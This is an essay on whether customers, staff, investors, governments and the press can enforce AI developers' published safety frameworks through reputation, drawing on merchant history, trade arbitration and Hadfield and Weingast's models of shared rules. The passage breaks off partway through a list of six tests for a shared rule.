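# Shared standards of conduct and the reputational enforcement of AI safety pledges

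## Reputational enforcement and the safety pledges of AI developers

Reputational enforcement makes a promise binding without a court, because whoever breaks it loses future dealings or standing. Merchants have relied on it when courts were too far away to be useful. It now matters for artificial intelligence because, since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have been publishing safety pledges that describe how they will test their models for severe dangers and what they will do if they find any. These pledges had no legal backing at first, and the laws that some American states have since passed still let the companies write much of the content. Much of the pledges' force therefore depends on whether customers, employees, investors, governments and the press would penalize a company for breaking its word. To do that together, they must first agree that the company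 has broken it.

### One customer or ten

A merchant ships goods to a distant port and hires an agent there to sell them. The agent unloads the cargo, pays the customs officers, chooses the buyer and the price, and sends back the remaining proceeds. The merchant can't watch any of this. Suppose the agent works for ten merchants, each worth 50 coins to him in future fees, and one of them sends a cargo from which he could steal 320 coins.

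Enforcement is bilateral when only the wronged party stops dealing with the offender. The agent then gains 320 coins from theft and loses one customer worth 50, so theft is profitable. Enforcement is multilateral when unharmed parties withdraw too. If the other nine merchants also leave, the agent loses 500 coins to gain 320, and honesty becomes more profitable than theft.

The economic historian Avner Greif used this kind of reasoning to explain how the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, could trust agents overseas. He argued that no Maghribi would hire an agent who had embezzled from one of them. The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reject this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008), arguing that the Maghribis used formal legal mechanisms and that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition of traders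 working this way. The arithmetic does not depend on which account is correct.

Greif also pointed out that the collective threat weakens when merchants disagree about what counts as cheating. Suppose that instead of stealing the cargo outright, the agent sells it cheaply to a cousin, who resells it and shares the profit, so that the agent again comes away with 320 coins. Six of the ten merchants call this cheating and leave, while the other four stay because they think an agent may sell to whomever he likes. Losing six merchants costs the agent 300 coins, so he is still 20 ahead, though losing a seventh would have left him worse off. All ten merchants know what happened, and the four stay because they have a different idea of what an agent owes, not because they are lenient.

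A breach is conduct that violates a stated rule or promise. The sale to the cousin is a breach under the rule that six of the merchants have in mind, but ordinary trade under the rule that the other four have in mind. In Greif's account, the traders dealt with this through a merchants' law, a body of shared custom. AI developers and the people who watch them have no such custom, and the developers' safety pledges are only a few years old.

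### What the developers have promised

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the limit of what AI can do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer counts as "large" under the act when it and its affiliates have annual revenue of more than $500 million (McGuireWoods, 2025).

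A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks from its most capable models and what it will do if it finds them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Their titles differ, but their contents overlap. A framework usually begins with the risks it covers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the most common risks covered are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself.

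Each risk normally has a threshold, the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires a stated response. The response is mostly safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as security against theft or limits on misuse. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, where the model could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, safeguards must be in place during development too, even if the company plans no release. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote for a panel of governments,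 calls such pairings of a threshold with a response if-then commitments.

Someone also has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary of Nvidia's framework, the leader of a business unit must approve the use of a model at the fourth of five risk levels, and an independent committee, such as the company's own AI ethics committee, must approve it at the fifth. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), Future of Life Institute's graded comparison of nine leading developers, recommends removing that power.

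The frameworks are only partly alike. All twelve that METR compared contain deployment safeguards and some provision for accountability, but only nine contain capability thresholds in METR's sense, and only eight contain conditions for halting a model's development. An outsider who judges one company by another's framework may therefore accuse it of breaking a commitment it never made.

### Why the frameworks appeared, and how many there are

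METR proposed responsible scaling policies in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to adopt one, in September of that year, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recalls hoping that a written policy would compel its own staff to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and that rivals would adopt similar policies in a "race to the top". An Effective Altruism Forum essay, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and written by someone who helped METR develop and pitch the idea, gives a similar first goal. The hope was that a company that had declared it unsafe to train a model with a certain ability until certain protections existed would hurry to build them.

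Both hopes assume that a company would face consequences for ignoring the policy. If staff could freely ignore it, it would compel nobody, and a rival that copied it would have copied only a public statement.

Governments then took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Four more joined later. In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with published frameworks had more than doubled that year, to at least twelve. METR also counted twelve a month later: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) still counted twelve in the March 2026 revision of *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

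That leaves gaps, some of them at large companies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows six Seoul signatories with no framework, among them Mistral and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung have published documents of other kinds. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai (the present name of Zhipu AI), and its reviewers told Mistral to publish a full one. Published frameworks also change. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but by the following summer the current text was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

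Frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on them, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office notes that it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework every year. They must also comply with what they publish. This gives the promise some legal force, but the developer still chooses most of the wording. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents this as a deliberate choice: the companies hold much of the expertise, so they design the safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims.

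An attorney general who enforces such a law faces, at least at first, the same problem as the ten merchants, which is that someone must decide whether the conduct departed from the promise. California may yet change this arrangement. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) includes recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all developers, though these had not gone beyond recommendations by early December 2026.

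### Who could make a developer pay

An audience is any group whose reaction can harm a developer. Customers can switch to another company. Employees can leave, and job candidates can turn down offers. Investors can refuse new capital or demand better terms for it. Governments can withhold contracts, refuse permission to release a model, or stop accepting voluntary promises in place of rules. Rival developers can abandon their own precautions, since costly ones are harder to defend to shareholders once a competitor has dropped them. The press can treat a developer's claims with more suspicion, and the other groups often learn of a developer's conduct from its reports.

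Some of these losses are large. The Future of Life Institute describes two from 2026. Anthropic forfeited a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of the company's Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds, within days of the model's public release.

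In neither case did the government punish a developer for breaking a safety pledge. In the Pentagon's case, the developer lost business because it held to a limit. Both episodes show how much a government can withhold, but they provide little evidence about whether the threat of withholding would keep a developer to its framework. A loss enforces a promise only to the extent that breaking the promise makes the loss more likely. If an agent's customers would leave him whether or not he stole, the threat of losing them gives him no reason to be honest.

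### Three questions about a broken pledge

People who argue about a broken pledge often confuse three questions: whether anyone saw what the developer did, whether it was a breach, and whether anyone will act on it.

Outsiders struggle to see whether developers keep their pledges, because most of the relevant conduct takes place inside the company. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the California law gave no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to rest on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since enacted a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, which answers part of the complaint, though it is new. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that outside checks on whether developers follow their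 own frameworks were still few, partly because public information was scarce and no standard audit existed. One reason to want such checks is a study of earlier voluntary commitments, cited in Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update, which found that companies had kept them unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft.

A customer who is convinced that a developer broke its word may still renew the contract, because switching suppliers is expensive or because the other supplier made no promise at all. Silence from customers is therefore poor evidence either that they thought the conduct acceptable or that they failed to notice it.

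Observers can disagree about whether a developer breached a pledge even when every relevant fact is public. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Its reviewers saw a "moving goalpost" and told Anthropic to reverse its change. GovAI looked at the same change and judged it better, on balance, for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice, although it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse. Both organisations were working from a published policy, but they disagreed about what a developer should do when it comes to think it cannot keep a promise.

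It is sometimes hard to separate what happened from whether it broke a pledge. The Future of Life Institute also recounts how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a question about the company's possible role in a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had kept the final decision. That answer is coherent if the rule concerns only who makes the final decision. Anyone with a broader rule in mind would want to know how the system was used before judging whether the company had followed it.

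The merchant example shows why the question of what counts as a breach deserves separate treatment. Suppose each of the ten merchants has a 90 per cent chance of learning what the agent did, is certain to class it as cheating, and then has a 90 per cent chance of leaving. Each is 81 per cent likely to leave, so the agent can expect to lose 405 coins, more than the 320 he stands to gain. If the conduct is ambiguous, so that each merchant is only 50 per cent likely to call it cheating, the expected loss falls to about 200 coins and the agent goes ahead. Better surveillance and firmer resolve would not be enough to deter him, because even if every merchant learned of everything and always left after what he considered a breach, the expected loss would be only 250 coins. Shared standards affect the chance that people who know what happened will agree on whether it was a breach.

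## How merchants and trade associations defined cheating

A group that wants to punish cheats together needs a shared definition of cheating. Greif thought the Maghribi traders got theirs from custom, and other economists have pointed to the judges at the medieval fairs of Champagne. Historians dispute both of these famous cases. The diamond and cotton trades of the twentieth century left much better records, including their rulebooks.

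### The Maghribis' default contract

A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) who sent flax to an agent in Palermo could not write a contract that covered every contingency. The price might fall before the ship arrived, or the only buyer might ask for credit. The agent could write for new instructions, but letters travelled by sea, and the chance to sell could be gone before an answer came. He therefore used his own judgment where the merchant's instructions had gaps.

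In a 1993 article on the Maghribis, Greif argued that the merchants' law served as a default contract. Where a merchant had given his agent no instructions, custom determined what an honest agent would do. An agent who followed custom kept his good name even if the sale went badly. Merchants who had no part in the sale could apply the same test, which a collective threat of punishment requires.

Greif's evidence includes a letter from a trader named Maymun ben Khalpha to Naharay ben Nissim, a merchant who was unhappy with his agent. Maymun defended the agent by appealing to the merchants' law. He was an outsider to the quarrel, but he judged it by a standard that he expected Naharay to accept. Greif admitted, however, that historians know little about what the merchants' law contained. It is impossible to tell, for example, how it would have treated the agent described earlier who sold the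 cargo to his cousin.

Greif also conceded that the custom made agents inflexible. An agent who took a better deal outside the usual practice risked his reputation, because distant merchants could see the departure more easily than the reason for it. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, quotes one agent who explained that he had acted as he did to keep anyone from accusing him of exceeding his orders.

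The traders could also go to court. In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie describe traders who went first to Jewish courts and then, if unsatisfied, to the Muslim authorities. Many also formed partnerships, legal agreements that fixed each side's investment, its share of the profits and the dates for presenting accounts. On this view, much of what an agent owed was written in a document that a judge could read.

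Greif (2008), in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, replied by counting documents. Almost everything historians know about the Maghribis comes from the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom for discarded papers. Greif searched a published collection of 745 merchant documents from it and found 29 court papers. Seventeen had nothing to do with trade, and thirteen of those concerned the estates of dead traders, which the law required a court to settle. Only three recorded a dispute over an overseas agent. Including every doubtful case raised the total to six, less than one per cent of the collection. He also estimated that about 75 per cent of agency relations had no legal contract.

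The counts show that merchants seldom took their agents to court, but they don't show why. Courts would also have heard few cases if fear of them kept agents honest. According to Greif, Edwards and Ogilvie later argued that the surviving papers are too skewed a sample to measure how much the courts mattered. The two sides are now somewhat closer than their language suggests. The abstract of the published version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* accepts that some traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped with informal enforcement. Greif writes that courts made cheating public and helped define which actions counted as cheating, so even in his account merchants did not rely on custom alone to define it.

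Greif also disagrees with Edwards and Ogilvie about the case of Abun ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily cancelled their dealings with him. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the known reprimand came from 315 miles away, well short of Sicily, and that the accusation was made in a court of law. Greif says the word they read as "court" meant any place where people gathered.

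Whoever is right, the case is weak evidence for a merchants' law, since merchants didn't need a special custom to know that embezzlement was wrong. It is better evidence of what can go wrong when no one has the authority to end a dispute. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, concluded that Abun cleared his name but had little success keeping or extending his network.

The law and the merchants also seem to have had different ideas about an agent's duties. Mosaic's *Did Maimonides Reform Jewish Law to Keep Jews Out of Islamic Courts?* (2018) describes an arrangement common among both Jewish and Muslim merchants, in which two traders each sold the other's goods in his own city. Yet the Talmud held agents less accountable than partners, according to the Jewish Review of Books' *Historical Agency*, a review of a book by the historian Mark Cohen. Cohen believes that the twelfth-century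 jurist Maimonides changed the rule in response to commercial reality. Many later authorities rejected or narrowed his ruling, and one wrote that an agent could avoid its consequences by agreeing in advance that he would not have to swear an oath. If Cohen is right, a merchant and a judge could have disagreed about whether an agent had done anything wrong.

### The judge at the fair

At the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants might deal with someone once and never see him again. If a buyer found that the goods were poor after the seller had gone home, no local judge could seize the seller's property. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) asks what use a judge could be without that power.

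They modelled each deal as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides gain from honesty but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If every trader knows how every other trader behaved last time, honesty can survive even when no two traders meet often, because a cheat's next partner will punish him. If traders know only about their own past deals and never meet the same partner twice, everyone cheats. Adding a judge can make honesty worthwhile again. The procedure runs as follows:

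1. Before a deal, each merchant pays the judge a fee to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A merchant whose partner cheated him may complain, at his own expense, but only if he made the inquiry beforehand.
4. The judge hears the complaint and awards damages if it is valid.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force him.
6. The judge keeps a permanent record of any refusal, and merchants who learn of it will not trade honestly with that person again.

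The damages have to be large enough to deter cheating and small enough that the cheat would rather pay than leave the market. Suppose that honest trade earns a merchant 1 coin and cheating an honest partner earns him α. The inquiry costs Q and a complaint costs C. Paying damages of J costs the cheat f(J), which may be more than J because some value disappears in the transfer. A coin from the next deal is worth δ today. The system holds together when

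(1 − Q)δ / (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

The term α − 1 on the right is the extra profit from cheating, which the damages must cancel out. The other term, f(C), ensures that the victim recovers at least the cost of complaining, since otherwise he would not complain. The left side is the value of all the cheat's future trade. He would refuse to pay if paying cost him more than that.

In the article's most demanding example, cheating earns 7 coins, 6 more than honest trade. An inquiry costs a third of a coin, a complaint costs 3 coins, half of any payment is lost in the transfer, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The victim must receive 3 coins to cover his complaint, so the cheat must pay 6, which cancels his extra profit. Exclusion would cost the cheat two-thirds of a coin in every later deal, a loss worth 6 coins today, so the threat of exclusion is just enough to make him pay.

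The judge saves a merchant from having to find his new partner's previous partners, ask them what happened, and decide whom to believe. The merchant instead asks the judge one yes-or-no question, and he has a selfish reason to ask it, because he can't complain later if he doesn't. Merchants also end up punishing the refusal to pay a judgment rather than the original cheating, and it is much easier to agree on whether someone has paid than on whether the cloth he delivered was good enough.

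The judge must still decide about the cloth, but the model leaves out the difficulty of doing so. Traders have only two moves, labelled "honest" and "cheat", and the judge always identifies them correctly, so the model cannot represent a disputed case such as the sale to the cousin. A later part of the article considers judges who demand bribes, and shows that the system can survive some such threats because a judge's reputation is valuable to him. Weingast later dropped the assumption that cheating is always easy to identify, in a model he built with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

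For the real fairs, Milgrom and colleagues assumed that judges could draw on the law merchant, a body of commercial law that merchants had developed themselves. They wrote that by the end of the eleventh century this law governed most commercial transactions in Europe and provided uniform standards across many places. Historians have since disputed their accounts of both the judges and the law.

Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs Lessons for Development* (2015) says more bluntly that there were no private judges and that a public court operated throughout each fair. The model is partly compatible with these findings, because Milgrom and colleagues allowed that the judge might be a local official, and a public court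 would still have had trouble reaching a merchant who had left for a distant city. But the fairs would then be a poor example of merchants managing without a government.

The criticism that matters more for shared standards is the legal historian Emily Kadens's argument, in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* (2012), that a uniform customary law could not have existed. The commercial rules that spread widely came from contracts and statutes, while custom mostly stayed local because it changed as people carried it from place to place. Merchants could trade without a law that crossed borders because they had brokers and other intermediaries. In *The Medieval Law Merchant* (2015), Kadens adds that local governments protected merchants' legal rights. According to an excerpt from that article republished by Brewminate, English polemicists in the seventeenth century largely invented the idea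 of a universal law made by merchants.

*‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* (Almendares 2025), a sympathetic review of the economists' model, also mentions research that questions whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code. The model works without such a code, but it requires a judge whose verdicts merchants accept. If Kadens is right, a uniform custom cannot explain why merchants would have accepted the judge's verdicts.

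### Rulebooks for diamonds and cotton

A recognised interpreter is a person or body whose reading of an unclear rule everyone accepts as final. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein studied two trades that had one. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) describes the New York Diamond Dealers Club, whose 2,000 members then handled about 80 per cent of the rough diamonds entering the United States. Dealers closed a sale with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche". A written club rule made an oral offer binding once the dealers had spoken those words.

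The rules became more detailed where a dealer could exploit a gap. A buyer could make an offer by having the stone sealed in an envelope, with his terms and the date on the outside and his signature across the seal. Unless he specified otherwise, the offer stood until one o'clock the next day. A buyer who changed his mind might stop answering his telephone until the deadline passed, then easily invent an excuse. The club therefore allowed a seller who couldn't reach the buyer, for whatever reason, to write his acceptance on the envelope and have a director certify the time.

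Every member also agreed in writing to take disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators. A member who went to court instead, without the club's permission, faced a fine or expulsion. The arbitrators kept their judgments secret as long as the loser paid promptly. As in the model of the fairs, ignoring a judgment damaged a dealer's reputation, while a dealer who lost an honest disagreement could pay and carry on.

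The cotton trade relied even more on written rules. In *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, Bernstein (2001) found that American mills bought at least three-quarters of their cotton under the Southern Mill Rules. An association of cotton merchants and an association of mills adopted these rules jointly, so neither side set its own obligations alone. Amendments were slow because both memberships had to ratify them. In 1952 an official of the merchants' association warned that a change usually took at least a couple of years.

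The rules left little to anyone's sense of fairness. A buyer had seven business days after receiving the cotton to claim for a shortage in weight, and ten to complain about quality. The two associations set up a separate board to make binding decisions about quality, and from 1972 the US Department of Agriculture did the testing. Bernstein points out that a test can show whether a shipment matched the contract, but not whether the seller sent the wrong cotton on purpose. This limits what the test can reveal about a seller's character, but it also lets the two sides settle the claim without arguing about motives.

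Other disputes between merchants and mills went to a Board of Appeals with two arbitrators, one chosen by each association. They worked only from documents, with the parties' names removed, and could appoint a third arbitrator if they disagreed. Between 1975 and 1996 the board heard 28 cases and never needed a third arbitrator. That is impressive, given that the two arbitrators came from opposite sides of the market, but it doesn't prove that the rules had only one possible reading, since the arbitrators may sometimes have compromised.

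The board sent its written opinions to all members of both associations, again without the parties' names. Most opinions set out the facts, the rule and the arbitrators' reasons. When one opinion in the early 1990s was short and unclear, 33 members asked for the entire record of the case. Members could learn from the opinions what counted as a breach without learning who had committed it. Some members also wanted names, which a boycott requires. In 1967 the chairman of a very large cotton company demanded the name of a seller who had refused to accept an arbitration.

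This kind of arbitration also depends on merchants continuing to trust the arbitrators. The legal scholar Barak Richman reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that diamond merchants have come to trust each other less in recent years and have also lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

### When trades tried to write down their customs

Bernstein tested whether trade rulebooks merely recorded what everyone in the trade already knew. She studied the hay, grain and feed, textile and silk trades of the early twentieth century because the same people had made similar deals in them for a long time, which should make shared customs most likely. Each trade set out to write down its customs so that its arbitrators would have rules to apply. If the customs had been uniform and well known, this should have been quick.

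Most merchants and trade associations took years to define cheating. Bernstein (2018), in *The Myth Of Trade Usages*, recounts that hay dealers could not agree on what a bale was. A large bale in New York differed from a large bale in the western states, and some dealers defined a bale by size and others by weight. One dealer proposed that buyers should request certain freight charges within a "reasonable time", and others ridiculed the suggestion. When they tried to name a definite period, one said fifteen days and another nine months.

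Merchants disagreed about terms even when they worked close together. The textile merchants had worked for over thirty years in a district centred on three blocks of lower Manhattan, and they still disagreed about the meaning of "first quality" and "second quality". They took eighteen years to produce their rules, which ran to thirty-nine pages. Disputes over key terms, including some that the rules defined, continued for another twenty years before they began to ease.

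Lumber is an even better example, because defenders of unwritten custom like to cite it. Everyone in the trade knew that a "2x4" did not measure two inches by four, but they did not agree on its actual size, which varied between the West and the South, between wet and dry wood, and between the mill and the lumber yard. The trade associations eventually asked the federal government to settle the matter, and it adopted a product standard in 1964.

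Bernstein thinks it unlikely that the dealers were only pretending to disagree to get a rule that favoured them. Her survey of grain and feed traders around Amarillo, Texas, in the late 1990s supports this view, because the respondents had no rule to win. She asked whether there were unwritten practices they expected their partners to follow. Seventy-two per cent said yes, but none could give an example at first. After further prompting, 65 per cent gave one. Half of these examples were already in the industry's written rules, and most of the others were maxims such as "my word is my bond".

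The traders said that they shared customs, and they seem to have believed it. They could go on believing it as long as nobody asked for details. A group like this may feel sure that it would recognise cheating and still disagree when a case arises.

Bernstein did find some agreement, such as that hay should not smell bad. She cautions that her studies may not be extensive enough to disprove that shared trade customs exist in general. Gillette (2004) describes how scholars who want courts to look to custom reply that it has a broad influence on commercial life, and that Bernstein has at most identified conditions in which relying on it works badly. Traders could agree about most ordinary deals and differ only about borderline ones, but the borderline deals produce the hard cases in which a group has to decide whether to punish.

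### If the critics are right

If Edwards and Ogilvie are right about the Maghribis and the fairs, and Kadens is right about the law merchant, then neither of the famous medieval cases shows a large, scattered group punishing cheats on the strength of unwritten custom alone. On their accounts, the Maghribis had courts and written partnerships, the fairs had a public court, and merchants elsewhere had customs that differed from town to town. That would remove the best precedents for expecting the customers, staff and regulators of AI developers to arrive at a shared standard just by watching the industry for long enough. Bernstein's textile merchants did not arrive at one even after thirty years in the same few streets.

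The critics undermine the idea that a shared standard develops on its own, but not the need for one, which rests on the arithmetic in the example of the ten merchants. Kadens traces the rules that spread widely to contracts and statutes, which somebody had to write. The textile merchants negotiated their common rules, and the lumber trade got its standard by asking the government.

The cotton trade is the strongest remaining case, and the arguments about medieval history do not affect it. Its members could agree on what counted as a breach because both sides of the market had written the rules, the rules used dates and measurements where possible, and arbitrators from both sides decided the rest. A developer's safety framework differs from the Southern Mill Rules at least in authorship, since the developer writes its own obligations.

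Kadens describes how medieval merchants could trade across places with different customs by dealing through brokers, who helped them bridge the differences. Someone who knew each AI developer's framework well could play a similar role, judging every company by its own rules. But a broker only has to help two parties deal with each other. For strangers to punish a breach together, they must also trust the broker's word that a breach occurred.

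## What a shared rule must do before a group can punish together

Most models of collective punishment assume that everyone already agrees on what cheating is. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) asked when people who disagree about what cheating is, and have no court or police, will still punish the same conduct. A private standard (their "idiosyncratic logic") is one person's or audience's own view of what counts as a breach. A common classification (their "common logic") is a public way of sorting conduct into breach and not breach that everyone uses and knows that everyone else uses. Hadfield and Weingast concluded that a common classification can make collective punishment work even when it matches nobody's private standard.

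Hadfield and Weingast kept this conclusion in the published version, *What is Law?* (2012). Their companion paper, *Law without the State* (2012), applied the idea to medieval Iceland, gold-rush California and medieval merchants. The calculations below follow the 2011 draft, which sets out the costs of starting and joining a boycott separately.

### Two buyers and one seller

Two buyers, A and B, each buy a good from the same seller in every period and pay a price P in advance. Proper delivery costs the seller c. From time to time, the seller can save that cost by delivering something worse. A buyer who feels cheated can punish the seller only by staying away for one period, which costs the seller a profit of P − c. As in the model of the fairs, a coin earned in the next period is worth δ today.

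Suppose that P is 10 coins, c is 5.5 and δ is 0.9. The seller's profit over two periods is then as follows.

| What happens | Seller's profit | Coins |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is honest with both buyers | 2(P − c) + 2δ(P − c) | 17.1 |
| Seller cheats one buyer, who then stays away | P + (P − c) + δ(P − c) | 18.55 |
| Seller cheats one buyer, and both stay away | P + (P − c) | 14.5 |

Cheating saves the seller 5.5 coins. Losing one buyer for a period costs it δ(P − c), or about 4 coins, so it cheats. Losing both costs it 8.1 coins, so it stays honest. In general, one boycotter fails when c > δ(P − c), which rearranges to

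c > δP / (1 + δ),

and two boycotters succeed when c < 2δ(P − c), which rearranges to

c < 2δP / (1 + 2δ).

With these numbers, the two bounds are about 4.74 and 6.43 coins. If cheating saved the seller less than 4.74 coins, each buyer could protect itself through bilateral enforcement. If it saved more than 6.43, both buyers together could not deter it. Between the two bounds, the buyers can deter cheating only by acting together.

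This need comes partly from the assumption that a boycott lasts one period. A lone buyer could deter the seller by staying away for two periods, which would cost the seller about 7.7 coins. But the buyer would also go without the good for twice as long, and would at best protect only itself.

The two buyers can't coordinate a boycott by agreeing to leave a seller whenever either feels cheated, because neither can see the other's private standard. Hadfield and Weingast give the example of a manufacturer that has learned to run its factory without keeping stock, and so may need goods sooner than the ten days everyone else in the market considers acceptable. The other buyer can't tell when the manufacturer has a genuine grievance. The seller can't tell either, so it can't avoid a boycott by behaving well.

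### When a buyer will join

A public rule gives the seller and both buyers a shared standard. In the 2011 draft, the seller breaks such a rule, and buyer A boycotts the seller for two periods and announces the rule as its reason. Buyer B watches during the first period, then decides whether to join the boycott in the second. If B joins, everyone expects both buyers to boycott the seller after any later breach, and the seller stops breaking the rule.

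Whether B joins depends on the overlap, r, between its private standard and the rule, meaning the share of the acts B would privately call cheating that the rule also counts as a breach. Suppose the good is worth 20 coins to B if the seller delivers properly and nothing if the seller cheats, and that the seller has a 30 per cent chance of being able to cheat B in each period. Without deterrence, B always pays 10 coins and gets the good's value 70 per cent of the time, so it gains 4 coins per period on average. Preventing all cheating would add 6 coins per period, and a rule with overlap r would add 6r.

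B gives up 4 coins by staying away once. In return, it gets 6r coins in every later period, worth 54r today. It should therefore join if 54r is at least 4, which requires an overlap of at least about 0.07.

Buyer A has a harder decision. It gives up 4 coins now and another 4 in the next period, a total worth 7.6 coins today. Its protection starts a period later and is worth 48.6r, but only if B joins. If A thinks that has an even chance, it expects to gain 24.3r, so it needs an overlap r of at least about 0.31.

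Let V be the value of the good, θ the chance of an opportunity to cheat, and p the chance that B joins. The least overlap is then

- for the buyer who joins, r = W(1 − δ) / δ
- for the buyer who goes first, r = W(1 − δ²) / (pδ²)

where W = [(1 − θ)V − P] / θV. W compares what a buyer already gains from each period's trade with what complete protection would add, which here is 4 coins against 6.

An overlap of only 0.07 is enough for B to help enforce a rule that misses 93 per cent of the conduct it objects to, because B loses one period's trade by boycotting but gains protection that continues indefinitely. The rule can therefore differ from everyone's view, as long as it protects every buyer whose help is needed. If A chose a rule that covered only wrongs against A, B would gain nothing by joining, and A's boycott would fail.

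Because the figure is higher for the first buyer, a rule may be good enough for buyers to join a boycott but not for any of them to start one. If A thought the chance of being joined was below about 16 per cent, it would not start a boycott even under a rule that matched its own view exactly.

Dependence on the seller makes both decisions harder. If the good were worth 40 coins instead of 20, with everything else unchanged, the minimum overlap would rise to 0.17 for the follower and 0.70 for the leader. Similarly, a business that has built its products around one developer's model might object strongly to a broken safety pledge but still be unwilling to leave first.

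Once the arrangement is running, each buyer has a further reason to join a boycott. In Hadfield and Weingast's account, a buyer who ignores a clear breach leads the others to conclude that the rule no longer suits that buyer. They then stop expecting joint boycotts, and the seller goes back to cheating. A buyer who still values the rule takes part to prevent this. Hadfield and Weingast reject the explanation found in many models, including one version of the Champagne fairs model, that people punish cheats because others would punish them for failing to do so.

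Group punishment works only if everyone agrees that there was a breach. If the case is unclear, a buyer who keeps trading with the accused company may have lost interest in the rule or read it differently. The other buyers can't tell which, so they don't know whether to expect that buyer to help punish the next breach.

### Separate judgments and a shared verdict

Groups that judge an act separately can easily disagree about it. Suppose that customers, employees, investors, a government and the press each have a 60 per cent chance of calling a developer's act a breach, and that each judges independently. All five will call it a breach about 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵). If they all accept a single verdict that has a 60 per cent chance of being "breach", all five will call it a breach 60 per cent of the time.

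Real audiences read the same news and notice each other's reactions, so their judgments are not independent. Without a shared verdict, the true chance that all five object would therefore lie somewhere between 8 and 60 per cent. The difference also depends on the assumption that all five must object to deter the developer. On average, three audiences object in both versions of the example. If any three were enough, separate judgments would deter the developer 68 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a shared verdict.

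A shared rule also lets the developer work out the verdict before it acts, an advantage that holds however many audiences are needed. The seller in the earlier example saves 5.5 coins by cheating and loses 8.1 if both buyers leave. If it can't predict what they will object to, and each has a 60 per cent chance of leaving after any given act, its expected loss is about 4.9 coins, so it cheats at every opportunity. If a public rule instead covers 60 per cent of those opportunities and the seller knows which ones, it behaves honestly in those cases and cheats in the rest. The rule prevents 60 per cent of the cheating, whereas unpredictable objections to the same share of cases prevented none.

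### Six tests for a shared rule

*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) lists the features a rule needs to coordinate punishment. It calls them legal attributes because legal philosophers had already used similar lists to describe the rule of law. It derives its own list from what a buyer has to know before deciding to boycott. The list can be condensed into six tests.

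1. The rule is public. Every audience can read it, along with any earlier decisions about what it means.
2. It gives one clear answer. Two careful people who apply it to the same facts reach the same verdict, and each expects the other to reach it.
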